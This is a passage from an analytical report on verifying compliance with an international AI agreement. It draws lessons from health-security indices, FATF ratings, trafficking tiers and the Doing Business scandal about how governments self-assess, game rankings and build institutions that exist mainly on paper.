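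Some differences come from the technology. Stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Nuclear-style accounting can therefore work for chips but not for the models trained on them. Nuclear work also often leaves particles behind, which inspectors can sample for signs of undeclared material, whereas a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used for permitted work.

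The IAEA's timetable would also be too slow for an AI agreement. Its analysts class a route to weapons material as "near term" if it would take a state two years or less. An ISSAS mission needs up to a year of preparation, and any follow-up typically comes two to four years later. A few hundred hidden chips could take only weeks to finish a training run that the MIRI draft bans, and a review of a state's chip accounting would be out of date within months if the state were importing hardware quickly.

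## Whether scores agree with each other, with outside assessors and with later performance

Visiting experts gave Japan's nuclear regulator a mostly favourable review in 2007, but the regulator failed badly four years later. One case cannot show how often assessments miss a serious weakness, but statistics from many countries give a better idea. Researchers have compared indices with each other, governments' self-assessments with the judgement of visiting experts, and scores with later events. Only the last comparison tests predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts the performance it is meant to measure.

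### Agreement between AI indices

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, calculated the correlation between each pair of five indices that rate countries on AI or digital technology: the Government AI Readiness Index and those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Stanford University, the OECD and the news company Tortoise Media. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one index that a straight-line prediction from the other explains.

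The ten pairs had an average correlation of 0.47, and at that level one index accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. Levy Yeyati then added two indices of AI governance, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which lowered the average to 0.33. The eleven new pairs must therefore average about 0.2. The last column below gives the number of countries in the smaller index of each pair, which is the most the two could have in common.

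| Pair | Correlation | Most countries in common |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index and IMF | 0.93 | 174 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 36 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 40 |
| Government AI Readiness Index and AGILE | 0.50 | 40 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 36 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 | 44 |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 | 36 |

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Tortoise scores countries on their AI industry and Stanford on their research, and a country can be strong in both without having a capable civil service. China ranks second on both of these indices, 23rd on the Government AI Readiness Index, 29th on the IMF's index and first on AGILE. But the indices also disagree when they are meant to measure the same thing. Their scores for innovation and research have an average correlation of only 0.58.

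The choice of countries also affects the correlations. Stanford covers 36 countries, most of them rich or large, and correlations tend to be smaller among similar countries. The IMF and Oxford Insights rate countries as different as Denmark and Chad, and almost any two measures of government would put Denmark ahead. Two indices with a correlation of 0.93 worldwide could still disagree a good deal about the few dozen states that host large data centres.

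Rich countries tend to do well on everything, but Levy Yeyati's figures suggest that national income explains only part of the 0.93 correlation. Income per person, together with a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean, accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in the Government AI Readiness Index and 43 per cent in the IMF's. If the two indices had nothing else in common, their correlation would be roughly √0.39 × √0.43, or 0.41. Removing income and region from both still leaves a correlation of about 0.88. These estimates are rough, because some rows in the data probably repeat. The notes to one of his charts count 364 countries with scores from Oxford Insights, nearly twice as many as exist.

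Shared inputs may explain much of the remaining agreement between the indices. The two agree most closely on infrastructure (0.92), where index builders have few worldwide datasets to choose from, and less closely on skills (0.78) and innovation (0.75). If both take a country's internet access from the same UN statistics, they will agree about that country even when its government has supplied a false figure. This kind of agreement shows that the indices are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

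The 0.93 also describes the 2023 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, from before the overhaul of 2025.

The figures in his appendix are the most relevant to whether institutions exist only on paper. AGILE scores countries separately on their AI governance instruments and on how effective their governance is, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.29. The correlation between AGILE's effectiveness score and the Oxford Insights governance score is just 0.16. That would be alarming if the effectiveness score measured enforcement, but its name alone does not establish that it does. The sample also has at most 40 countries, so a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a moderate positive one (a 95 per cent interval of about −0.16 to 0.45).

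### Self-assessments and expert visits in public health

The International Health Regulations are a large test of how honestly and accurately treaty members rate themselves. They require 196 states to maintain the capacity to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks, and each state must report its own progress every year. Until 2017 governments used a 256-item questionnaire that gave them a percentage score for each of 13 capacities, such as surveillance and laboratories.

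After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, many expert panels concluded that the answers did not necessarily reflect what countries could do. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016. When a government asks for an evaluation, it first rates itself, and then a team of outside experts visits for a week and settles on scores from 1 to 5.

Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, found 32 countries that had both kinds of score from the same year. The external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale, enough to turn a good result into a mediocre one.

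The size of the gap depends on how percentages are converted into points. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, divided each percentage by 20. That puts the questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, but the experts' scale starts at 1, so a country with no capacity would appear to have underrated itself by a full point. Using 1 + 4 × the percentage / 100 instead puts both on a scale from 1 to 5 and makes the gaps larger, as these average scores for 2016 show.

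| Capacity | Self-assessment | External score | Gap, dividing by 20 | Gap, matching both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 87.7% | 3.31 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Preparedness | 75.0% | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Human resources | 63.4% | 2.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The self-assessed averages cover 127 countries and the external averages cover 74, so the table shows the effect of the conversion better than it shows the true gap. Still, the published estimate of 1 to 1.5 points is, if anything, probably too low. Tsai and Turbat found no significant gap for human resources. They suggested that this is because every country has at least some trained staff it can cite, but the conversion may also be part of the reason.

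Tsai and Turbat mainly asked whether governments exaggerate more when nobody at home can contradict them. They expected smaller gaps in countries that Freedom House rates highly on civil liberties, because journalists and citizens there can challenge a false claim. In a simple comparison, freer countries were instead more common in the group with large gaps. Once Tsai and Turbat allowed for human development, a UN measure of health, education and income, civil liberties no longer made a significant difference. Higher development roughly tripled the odds of a large gap (odds ratio 3.18, 95 per cent interval 1.71 to 5.93).

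Tsai and Turbat suspect that experts in developed countries interpret the questions differently from the visitors. Developed countries may also have larger gaps simply because they start with higher scores, in which case the gaps would not be evidence about their honesty. A government that gives itself 20 per cent gets 1 point after the conversion, which is the lowest score visiting experts can give, while one that gives itself 95 per cent can be marked down a long way. Under either explanation, the study gives the parties to an AI agreement no reason to accept the self-assessments of rich democracies without checking them.

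Better questions seem to bring governments' self-scores closer to those of outside assessors. In 2018 WHO replaced the questionnaire with 24 indicators, and for each one a government picks which of five described levels it meets. Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, compared the old and new tools with external evaluations.

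| | Old questionnaire, 2017 | Revised tool, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessment | 75% | 53.2% |
| Average external score | 56% | 52.6% |
| Correlation between them | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The average gap fell from 18 percentage points to about half a point. Kandel and colleagues, who worked for WHO, credit the clearer levels and the experience governments had gained from external evaluations. The second reason complicates the result, because a ministry that has just received its scores from visiting experts can copy them into its next self-assessment, and the two will then agree closely whatever the quality of the questions. Kandel and colleagues do not give the number of countries in either year, or separate those that had already hosted a visit from those that had not.

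Governments may also have rated themselves lower because they expected a visit from outside assessors. Self-assessed scores fell significantly between 2016 and 2017, while the old questionnaire was still in use. Tsai and Turbat mention pressure from the coming evaluations as one possible cause, along with a better understanding of the standards and a lack of money for preparedness.

Questions in the two current tools mostly cover the same topics. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, matched 23 of the 24 self-assessment indicators to external ones. In ten of those matches, the external indicator tends to require more detail, so a state could pass the self-assessment with less. They recommend self-assessment for following progress in the four or five years between external visits. Those visits are voluntary,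 and few high-income countries have requested one. The same pattern would be awkward for an AI agreement, because most of the chips are in rich countries.

Razavi and colleagues add that close agreement between the tools does not show that either predicts how well a country will handle an emergency. The experts could make the same mistakes as the ministry.

### Self-assessed capacity and COVID-19

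The pandemic tested those predictions almost at once. In *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, Satria and Tsai (2025) examined 80 countries in 2021. They built a resilience score with three parts: how far a country had reopened, how severe its epidemic was, and its quality of life. Each part had four components, and a country got one point for each component on which it did better than average.

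Countries with higher self-assessed capacity did better on all three parts. After Satria and Tsai controlled for civil liberties and government effectiveness, only the relationship with quality of life remained significant. They conclude that the health regulations give too little weight to social matters, and propose a new indicator for public discussion of how to balance disease control against other needs.

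The evidence does not really support that conclusion. The quality-of-life measure consists of happiness, peacefulness, economic growth and human development. Most of these describe what a country was like long before the pandemic, so the result may only mean that prosperous countries have better health ministries.

The lack of a relationship with the epidemic's severity is also hard to interpret. Two of the four components of the severity measure are tests per case and the share of tests that come back positive, which are reciprocals. Deaths count only through the share of confirmed cases that were fatal, which depends heavily on how many mild cases a country finds. Satria and Tsai left out excess deaths because data were limited. Even government effectiveness had no significant relationship with this measure, so it may be too crude to detect much. The study also used scores from 2021 to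 explain events in 2021, when governments had already changed their health systems in response to the virus. The study is therefore only weak evidence that self-assessment fails, and it provides no evidence that it works.

### The Global Health Security Index and the dead

Much more research exists on the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

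In the first results, two assessments of health preparedness agreed with each other but apparently failed to predict what they were meant to predict. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that the index agreed well with WHO's external evaluations, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation with reported COVID-19 deaths per million was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations. Both correlations were weak and had the wrong sign, since countries rated as better prepared reported more deaths.

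Some of this depends on when the index is tested. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the index with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction that the index's builders would have expected.

A deeper problem is that governments count their own dead, and better-prepared governments count a larger share. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) divided reported COVID-19 deaths by estimates of the true number. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. If two countries at those averages each lost 1,000 people per million,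 the first would report 750 deaths per million and the second 90, so the first country's death rate would look more than eight times as high.

Age distorts the comparison further, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and rich countries have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for undercounting and then for age, while holding national income constant. With these corrections, the result reversed in their estimates for the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, before vaccines were widespread.

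| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate with a 10% higher index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated total deaths | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

An earlier study with the same lead author reached a similar conclusion. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in 183 countries. After adjusting for age, they found that better-prepared countries had lower mortality. According to a summary on the GHS Index website, this was true of the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity.

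These findings call for caution, partly because both teams included staff of NTI, which publishes the index, and two of the 2023 study's authors had helped to write it. The death totals are also partly guesses. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators, 2022) gave figures for 191 countries and territories but had suitable death records from only 74, and used a statistical model to fill in the others. If such a model assumes that countries with weak health systems lost more people, an index of health systems will appear to predict deaths that nobody counted. In one check, Ledesma and colleagues measured undercounting by the ratio of excess deaths to reported deaths. The index was significantly related to that ratio in one set of excess-death estimates, but not in those of WHO or *The Economist*.

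Income is again a rival explanation. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess mortality and GDP per head in a selection of countries, so GDP per head alone could have given a fairly good forecast without a preparedness index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this more directly in 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all the countries, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was no longer significant in most years. They suggest that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a forecast for countries at a similar level of development.

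The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ledesma and colleagues also split their sample, into four income groups, and in each group a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 9 to 22 per cent fewer age-adjusted deaths. None of the four results was statistically significant by itself. A modest relationship is hard to detect in small groups, and Jang and colleagues had only 59 countries to divide. Most plausibly, the index contains some information beyond national wealth, but not much.

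A PHCC briefing from New Zealand reports that the index strongly predicted lower mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with mortality in island countries. Several islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, a strategy that the index largely did not capture.

Jang and colleagues found significant relationships with mortality in 2021 for only two of the index's six categories, early detection and "risk environment", which covers factors such as stable government and public trust. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) found that risk environment was also clearly associated with lower age-adjusted deaths. The category for compliance with international norms, which includes cross-border agreements, had no clear relationship with either those deaths or the completeness of the records. This fits the suspicion that formal commitments are poor evidence of capacity,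 although results for a few categories in one pandemic cannot prove it.

### The missing test for cybersecurity

No comparable set of studies appears to exist for the Global Cybersecurity Index. The comparison of Costa Rica and Ukraine suggests that such studies would be worth doing, but they would be harder to do than in health. Researchers can use death records to estimate how many deaths a government missed, whereas a successful intrusion may go undetected, and there is no "normal year" of intrusions from which to calculate an excess.

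Simply correlating scores with reported breaches would probably repeat the early mistake with COVID-19. The index gives marks for laws that require companies to report breaches, so countries with good scores should report more breaches. Attackers also prefer rich targets. Researchers could avoid both problems by using measures that do not depend on governments' own reports, such as how quickly government agencies repair a publicly known software flaw, though this would test only a small part of what the index covers.

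### Separate ratings for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between law and practice because it rates the two separately. Assessors from other member governments examine whether a country has adopted FATF's 40 recommendations, which FATF calls technical compliance. They then judge how well the country achieves the eleven outcomes mentioned earlier, such as confiscating criminal money. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, the system now covers 205 jurisdictions.

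In a review of its work published in 2022, FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Only 21 per cent did well on effectiveness, according to the trade site CoinGeek. If both figures are shares of countries, at least 55 per cent of countries had adequate laws without adequate results.

Laws have continued to spread. NGM's *About the FATF* quotes the organisation's annual report for 2024–25, which puts technical compliance above 75 per cent "in all major areas of FATF's work", but gives no equally recent global figure for effectiveness. In the smaller field of cryptocurrency regulation, laws have also come before effective enforcement. In July 2026 FATF (2026) reported that 83 per cent of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws requiring firms to send identifying information with transfers, up from 73 per cent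 a year earlier. Many did not yet have effective supervision and enforcement.

An index that counted only laws would have recorded a great success in 2022. Still, GCFFC's *FATF’s Progress Under President Elisa de Anda Madrazo* argues that effectiveness is unlikely to last without legal powers and mandates, and some countries that had the laws but weren't rated effective may have passed them too recently to have results. The two percentages also use different pass marks, so part of the difference may reflect stricter judging of effectiveness.

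The effectiveness ratings also have serious weaknesses. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors cannot check whether a country has reduced it. They judge effectiveness from evidence such as prosecutions, confiscations and reports from banks. Many prosecutions may reflect excellent policing or a lot of crime. The assessors come from governments that will face assessment themselves, and the results feed directly into FATF's grey and black lists (FinIntegrity, *Understanding the FATF*, 2026). A harsh rating can therefore damage a country's economy, so everyone involved has a reason to argue about it.

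FATF took Cambodia off its grey list in February 2023, after deciding that the country had dealt with the weaknesses that put it there. FATF's report of July 2026 describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025, for customers including fraud gangs and North Korean hackers. The laundering was under way when FATF made its decision, though one company does not prove that the decision was wrong.

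FATF has responded by giving results more weight. Its current round of evaluations has a shorter cycle, according to the trade publication FST, and focuses on each country's largest risks. FATF (2026) announced in February that countries would also receive a list of recommended actions with deadlines. Austria, Italy and Singapore were among the first to go through the new process, and FATF adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June. It will be several more years before anyone can tell whether the changes have narrowed the gap.

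### The limits of prediction for an AI agreement

Nobody can yet test whether an AI readiness index for verification predicts compliance, because no verified AI agreement has produced a compliance record. Agreement between a new index and the old ones would prove little, as the health studies show. Comparing self-assessments with the findings of expert visits would be more useful, and governments could start doing so before any treaty exists. The comparison would show whether officials describe their offices accurately, but not how those offices would cope with a hidden computing cluster.

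Once an agreement was in force, researchers would face the same problem as in the pandemic. A diligent regulator would find missing chips and report late filings, while a negligent one would report no problems. Anyone who judged members by the number of problems they declared would conclude that good regulators cause violations. The correction for COVID-19 relied on estimates of deaths that governments had not reported, and an AI agreement would need an equivalent, such as the separate search for data centres described earlier.

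The number of relevant states would also be small. Even with data from up to 183 countries, the health studies could not easily separate preparedness from wealth. If 20 states held nearly all the large AI clusters, a correlation between scores and compliance would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most of the relationships in the health studies were weaker than that. Serious violations might also be too rare to allow a meaningful correlation.

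Differences in motive make later performance even harder to predict. Nearly every government wanted fewer of its citizens to die of COVID-19, so differences in capacity had a fair chance of showing up in the results. Some members of an AI agreement might want to evade it, and a capable state would be better at hiding a training run as well as finding one. A state with a high score could therefore be complying very well or hiding violations very well, and other members couldn't tell which from data on capacity alone.

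## How governments and donors respond to being scored

Ministers read their scores and react to them, although a statistical test assumes that scoring leaves a government unchanged. Some fix the weakness the rater found, while others produce whatever document will earn the points. Members rated under an AI agreement would probably react in both ways, and the design of the rating would affect which reaction was more common.

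### Copying the form of a working state

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask why many states have gained so little ability to carry out policy despite decades of reform efforts by governments and donors. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, a term they take from the sociology of organisations. It means adopting the outward form of an organisation that works elsewhere without acquiring its function.

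According to this argument, a regulator must persuade politicians, citizens and donors that it deserves its budget. It can show them results, or it can point out that its laws and structure match international best practice. Where nobody measures results well, the second option is easier and safer. Managers then have little reason to try anything new, and their staff do the minimum that the rules require.

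Donors encourage governments to set up institutions that look right but may not work. An aid agency has to report progress every year, and it can count laws passed and officials trained long before it can tell whether a regulator is doing its job, so it pays for laws and training. The new office looks like its model in a rich country and receives a similar workload, which it cannot handle. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing. When the office fails, the usual response is a better policy, more training or more money, and the same problem recurs.

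One example is Mozambique, which rewrote its public finance laws after its civil war and installed a modern payments system. In an assessment that donors designed, the country scored higher than every other African state except South Africa and Mauritius. But its indicators for laws and procedures averaged a B, while those for implementation averaged a C. Internal audit was weak, and powerful state-owned enterprises reported little about their spending. Officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they did not have.

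A gap of one letter grade doesn't show a government's motive, because a government that sincerely wanted better budgets would also pass the laws first and struggle to apply them. Mimicry implies that the gap will last, and Pritchett and colleagues use data from many countries to support that claim. They estimate each state's average rate of progress since independence and project that, at those rates, the 15 weakest states would take an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level. That number is fragile, since Haiti would need 583 years on one indicator and 4,080 on another. Their better evidence is a set of ratings from 1985 to 2009, in which the median country made no progress on either corruption or the quality of its bureaucracy.

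### Trafficking ratings and new laws

There is strong evidence that ratings can make governments act. Since 2001 the US State Department has rated other countries' efforts against human trafficking every year. Tier 1 is the best rating and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. When the ratings began, fewer than 10 per cent of states had made trafficking a crime. The share had risen to about 70 per cent by the time Kelley and Simmons tested, in *Politics by Number*, whether the ratings had contributed to the increase.

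The study followed countries from 2000 to 2011 and estimated the chance that a state without a full anti-trafficking law would adopt one in a given year. To count as full, a law had to cover both sex and labour trafficking, protect men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. The estimates controlled for civil liberties, women's share of seats in parliament, neighbouring countries' laws and ratification of the UN trafficking protocol. A country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to adopt a full law as one outside it, and the effect varied with the country's rating.

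| Rating a year earlier | Chance of adopting a full law, relative to an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

The differences between rated countries are the more persuasive evidence, because they do not depend on which countries the United States chose to rate. A country on the watch list was about 2.6 times as likely to act as one in Tier 2. A first demotion to the watch list or Tier 3 roughly doubled the chance of a new law three years later.

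Kelley and Simmons checked whether the State Department gave bad ratings to governments that were about to act anyway, and whether governments acted because they feared losing American aid. States with poor ratings tended to have more corruption and fewer civil liberties, which should have made reform less likely. Aid by itself had little effect on whether a country criminalised trafficking, and countries that did so received no extra aid. The main results also held when they left out the European Union, which requires its members to criminalise trafficking.

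Kelley later studied more than 8,500 American diplomatic cables and interviewed 90 people, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. The cables record officials' private reactions, including a French official's disbelief that France might share a tier with Nigeria. Some governments hired public relations firms to improve their image. American diplomats also press governments all year and encourage the media and civil society to do the same, as Kelley explains in Good Authority. A treaty secretariat that only published grades might therefore achieve less.

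The evidence above concerns only the passing of laws. Kelley and Simmons accept that passing a law is easier than enforcing it, but argue that passing one often makes enforcement possible. That is reasonable, since police need a criminal law before they can charge anyone. There is less evidence about what happens after a law passes, and it is less encouraging. GAO, the US government's auditor, concluded that the report's effect on governments' progress was not well understood. Wooditch (2011), in *The Efficacy of the State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report*, found that tier rankings had not improved over time, although stricter grading by the State Department could also explain this. Governments reported about 9,000 convictions worldwide for 2016, while the International Labour Organization estimated that there were about 20 million victims.

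Raters sometimes give governments credit for promising to act, even without passing a law. In 2014 the State Department moved China up from Tier 3 to the watch list, citing China's promise to close its re-education-through-labour camps. A year later, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report*, the department acknowledged that China had instead moved prisoners to another kind of detention where they still had to work.

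### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business index had an even wider influence. It rated the rules facing small and medium-sized firms, and by its 2020 edition it covered 190 countries, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Governments scored well if tasks such as starting a company or getting a building permit took little time and money.

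Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether reform sped up after 2006, when the Bank first ranked every country. All four of their measures of how hard it was to start a business improved after 2006, but they had been improving before, and only two showed a clear break from that trend. The coefficients imply that the number of procedures fell by about 2 per cent and the cost by about 5 per cent in the first year, though both results were of borderline statistical significance. Because each year's level depends partly on the last, the effects would eventually build up to roughly 9 and 15 per cent. The Bank had published data without a full ranking since 2002, so the test probably misses some of the index's influence.

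By 2015 more than 50 governments had also set up committees that used the index's data to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Each reform moved them up by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for other countries, apparently because the committees had learned which reforms earned the most points. Governments keen on reform may have been more likely to create a committee, although the two groups started with similar incomes, growth rates and rankings.

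Many leaders hoped that a better rank would attract investors, and Doshi and colleagues tested this on 150 American investment professionals. Each read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging market. One group also learned that it ranked 30th on the index, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the first group was 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing than the second. The group that saw no rank was only 0.15 points less willing than the first, a difference that could easily be chance, so the bad rank accounted for most of the gap. The experiment measured what investors said about an imaginary case, and real investors have far more information.

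Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index and, as prime minister, set a target of 50th place and later 30th. Officials drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost item by item. The central government ranked the Indian states on a similar scale and lobbied the Bank for a better score. When India rose 30 places into the top 100, Modi gave a major speech about it. Opposition leader Rahul Gandhi told him to ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

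Gandhi had a point, because the reforms that Doshi and colleagues counted were changes to formal rules. They cite Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, who compared the index with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found that the rankings were largely unrelated to what happened in practice. Firms in some countries that ranked poorly for building permits got their permits faster than firms in better-ranked countries. Pritchett also co-wrote *Looking Like a State*, so the two criticisms are not independent. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the quality of the reforms, and compare them to teaching to a test.

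The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Pritchett and colleagues argue that governments supply whatever raters reward, and the studies of rankings show governments doing so. They disagree about what happens after a law passes, which none of these studies measured directly. A rating could probably get dozens of governments to pass a chip-reporting law within a few years, but it is much harder to say how many would then fine an operator for ignoring it.

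### Altered data at the World Bank

The more governments cared about Doing Business, the more they had to gain from influencing the people who compiled it. In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought the conspiracy unlikely but did not find the index's numbers credible.

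In August 2020 the Bank suspended the index because of irregularities in its data. An internal review that December identified four affected countries and recalculated their ranks.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the Bank's board and reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. Chinese officials had complained about the country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating at the time with its members, including China, for more capital. The changes added less than one point to China's score but moved it up seven places.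 In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country replaced Jordan as the most improved. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her, and the fund's board kept her in the job.

The Bank ended Doing Business the day after receiving the report. Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies and has no overall ranking. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently both work in practice. Some of its data come from surveys of firms, and the Bank publishes the data so that outsiders can check the calculations. In the first edition, countries generally did better on regulations than on the public services needed to make them work. Doing Business mostly measured formal rules, so it would have missed much of that gap.

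### Who pays, and who fixes the gaps

The Bank had also sold governments advice on reform while it was scoring them. In 2021, a panel of outside economists led by Laura Alfaro told it to stop charging countries for coaching on scores it awarded. An adviser in this position can please a client by improving the country's regulations or by finding ways to gain points under the scoring method without real reform, and the higher score looks like success either way.

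ITU has a milder form of the same conflict, because it scores governments on cybersecurity and also offers to help them raise their scores. It helps them draft strategies, run drills and set up incident response teams, all of which can earn points in the index. There is no sign that it scores the governments it helps more generously, and it urges governments to look beyond their scores. But it also tells them that they can improve their positions partly by making sure its data on them are complete, which they can do without improving their defences. The help may still do some good whatever a government's motive. Officials who run a drill only for the points get some practice, though a strategy written for the same reason may never be carried out.

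What a donor rewards determines whether a state gains by looking ready or by looking needy. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, chose recipients using outside indices, including parts of Doing Business. When Kelley and Simmons wrote, it funded only countries that scored above the median, so a poor government had good reason to look capable. The IAEA's COMPASS programme creates the opposite incentive, because it builds its help around gaps in a state's nuclear accounting, and a government with no gaps to report would get little from it.

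The COMPASS pilot, which ended in March 2023, delivered 96 activities in seven states, according to the IAEA. Other member states supported it with money, staff or equipment. A Malaysian official called the programme a "game changer" and credited it with reviewed regulations, technical guidelines, new licence conditions and better training. Most of those are documents, and Pritchett and colleagues distrust totals like the 96 activities because a donor can reach them without making any country's accounts more accurate. But unlike most donors, the IAEA already inspects those accounts, so it could compare the number of errors before and after the help.

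UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is also meant to identify gaps. It grew out of a recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. A national team answers questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations instead of a rank. Levy Yeyati notes that a report shaped by local conditions is harder to compare with others. Donors, including the European Union and Japan, have paid for assessments in poorer countries, whose governments can also use a frank list of weaknesses as a list of projects that need funding.

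Chile was one of the first countries to complete UNESCO's assessment. In May 2024 its government published an updated national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presents both as results of its work, and they may well be, but Chile already had an AI policy from 2021 and might have updated it anyway. A new policy and a bill also don't show that Chile became better able to regulate AI. No study appears to have checked whether countries hired more regulators or enforced more rules after their UNESCO reports, so the assessment's effect on that ability is unknown.

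An AI agreement could easily give a government reasons both to overstate and to understate its readiness. A ministry might tell chip exporters that its register works and tell an assistance fund that it urgently needs one. If the exporters and the fund relied on the same assessment, any exaggeration that helped the ministry with one would hurt it with the other. But a government that cared only about chips would still claim to be ready even if it wasn't.

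### The evidence that governments "invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati argues that AI indices already distort policy, and that governments "invest for the index" when they should be meeting their citizens' needs. His clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose data and AI strategy includes the aim of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also says the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. He adds that several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible to index builders, even when they had budgeted almost nothing to carry them out.

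These examples show that governments care about their ranks, but not that they would have spent the money better without the indices. Saudi Arabia could pursue its target by training engineers or by paying for publicity. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that the Emirates had several reasons to recruit talent, and he calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal. He also suggests that good results on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI, but this example is weaker still, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before either index existed.

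The best support for the claim that governments invest to raise their index scores comes from outside AI. India's 46 proposals are an almost pure case of this, and the reform committees suggest that the practice was common. But Doing Business had the World Bank's backing and received about 65 per cent of online media mentions among eight comparable indices. No AI index is that dominant, and the leading ones often disagree, so a government that invested to rise on one might not rise on another. The claim is plausible for cheap items such as strategies, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for AI budgets as a whole.

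Oxford Insights overhauled its indicators in 2025, which may make it possible to test whether governments invest to raise their scores. If they do, they should soon become more active on the new items than on comparable ones that the index leaves out.

### What makes empty compliance more likely

The kind of evidence a rater accepts probably matters most. A government can publish a decree quickly, but coaching thousands of firms on how to answer a survey about permits would be much harder. Giving credit for plans is even riskier than giving credit for decrees, as the State Department found with China's camps. Self-assessment also tempts governments to overrate themselves, and health ministries gave themselves much higher scores than visiting experts did.

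Officials who want to improve need to know what the rater expects, but publishing the criteria also lets others work out the least they can get away with. A rater can reduce this problem by publishing the standard while keeping secret which records or sites it will check.

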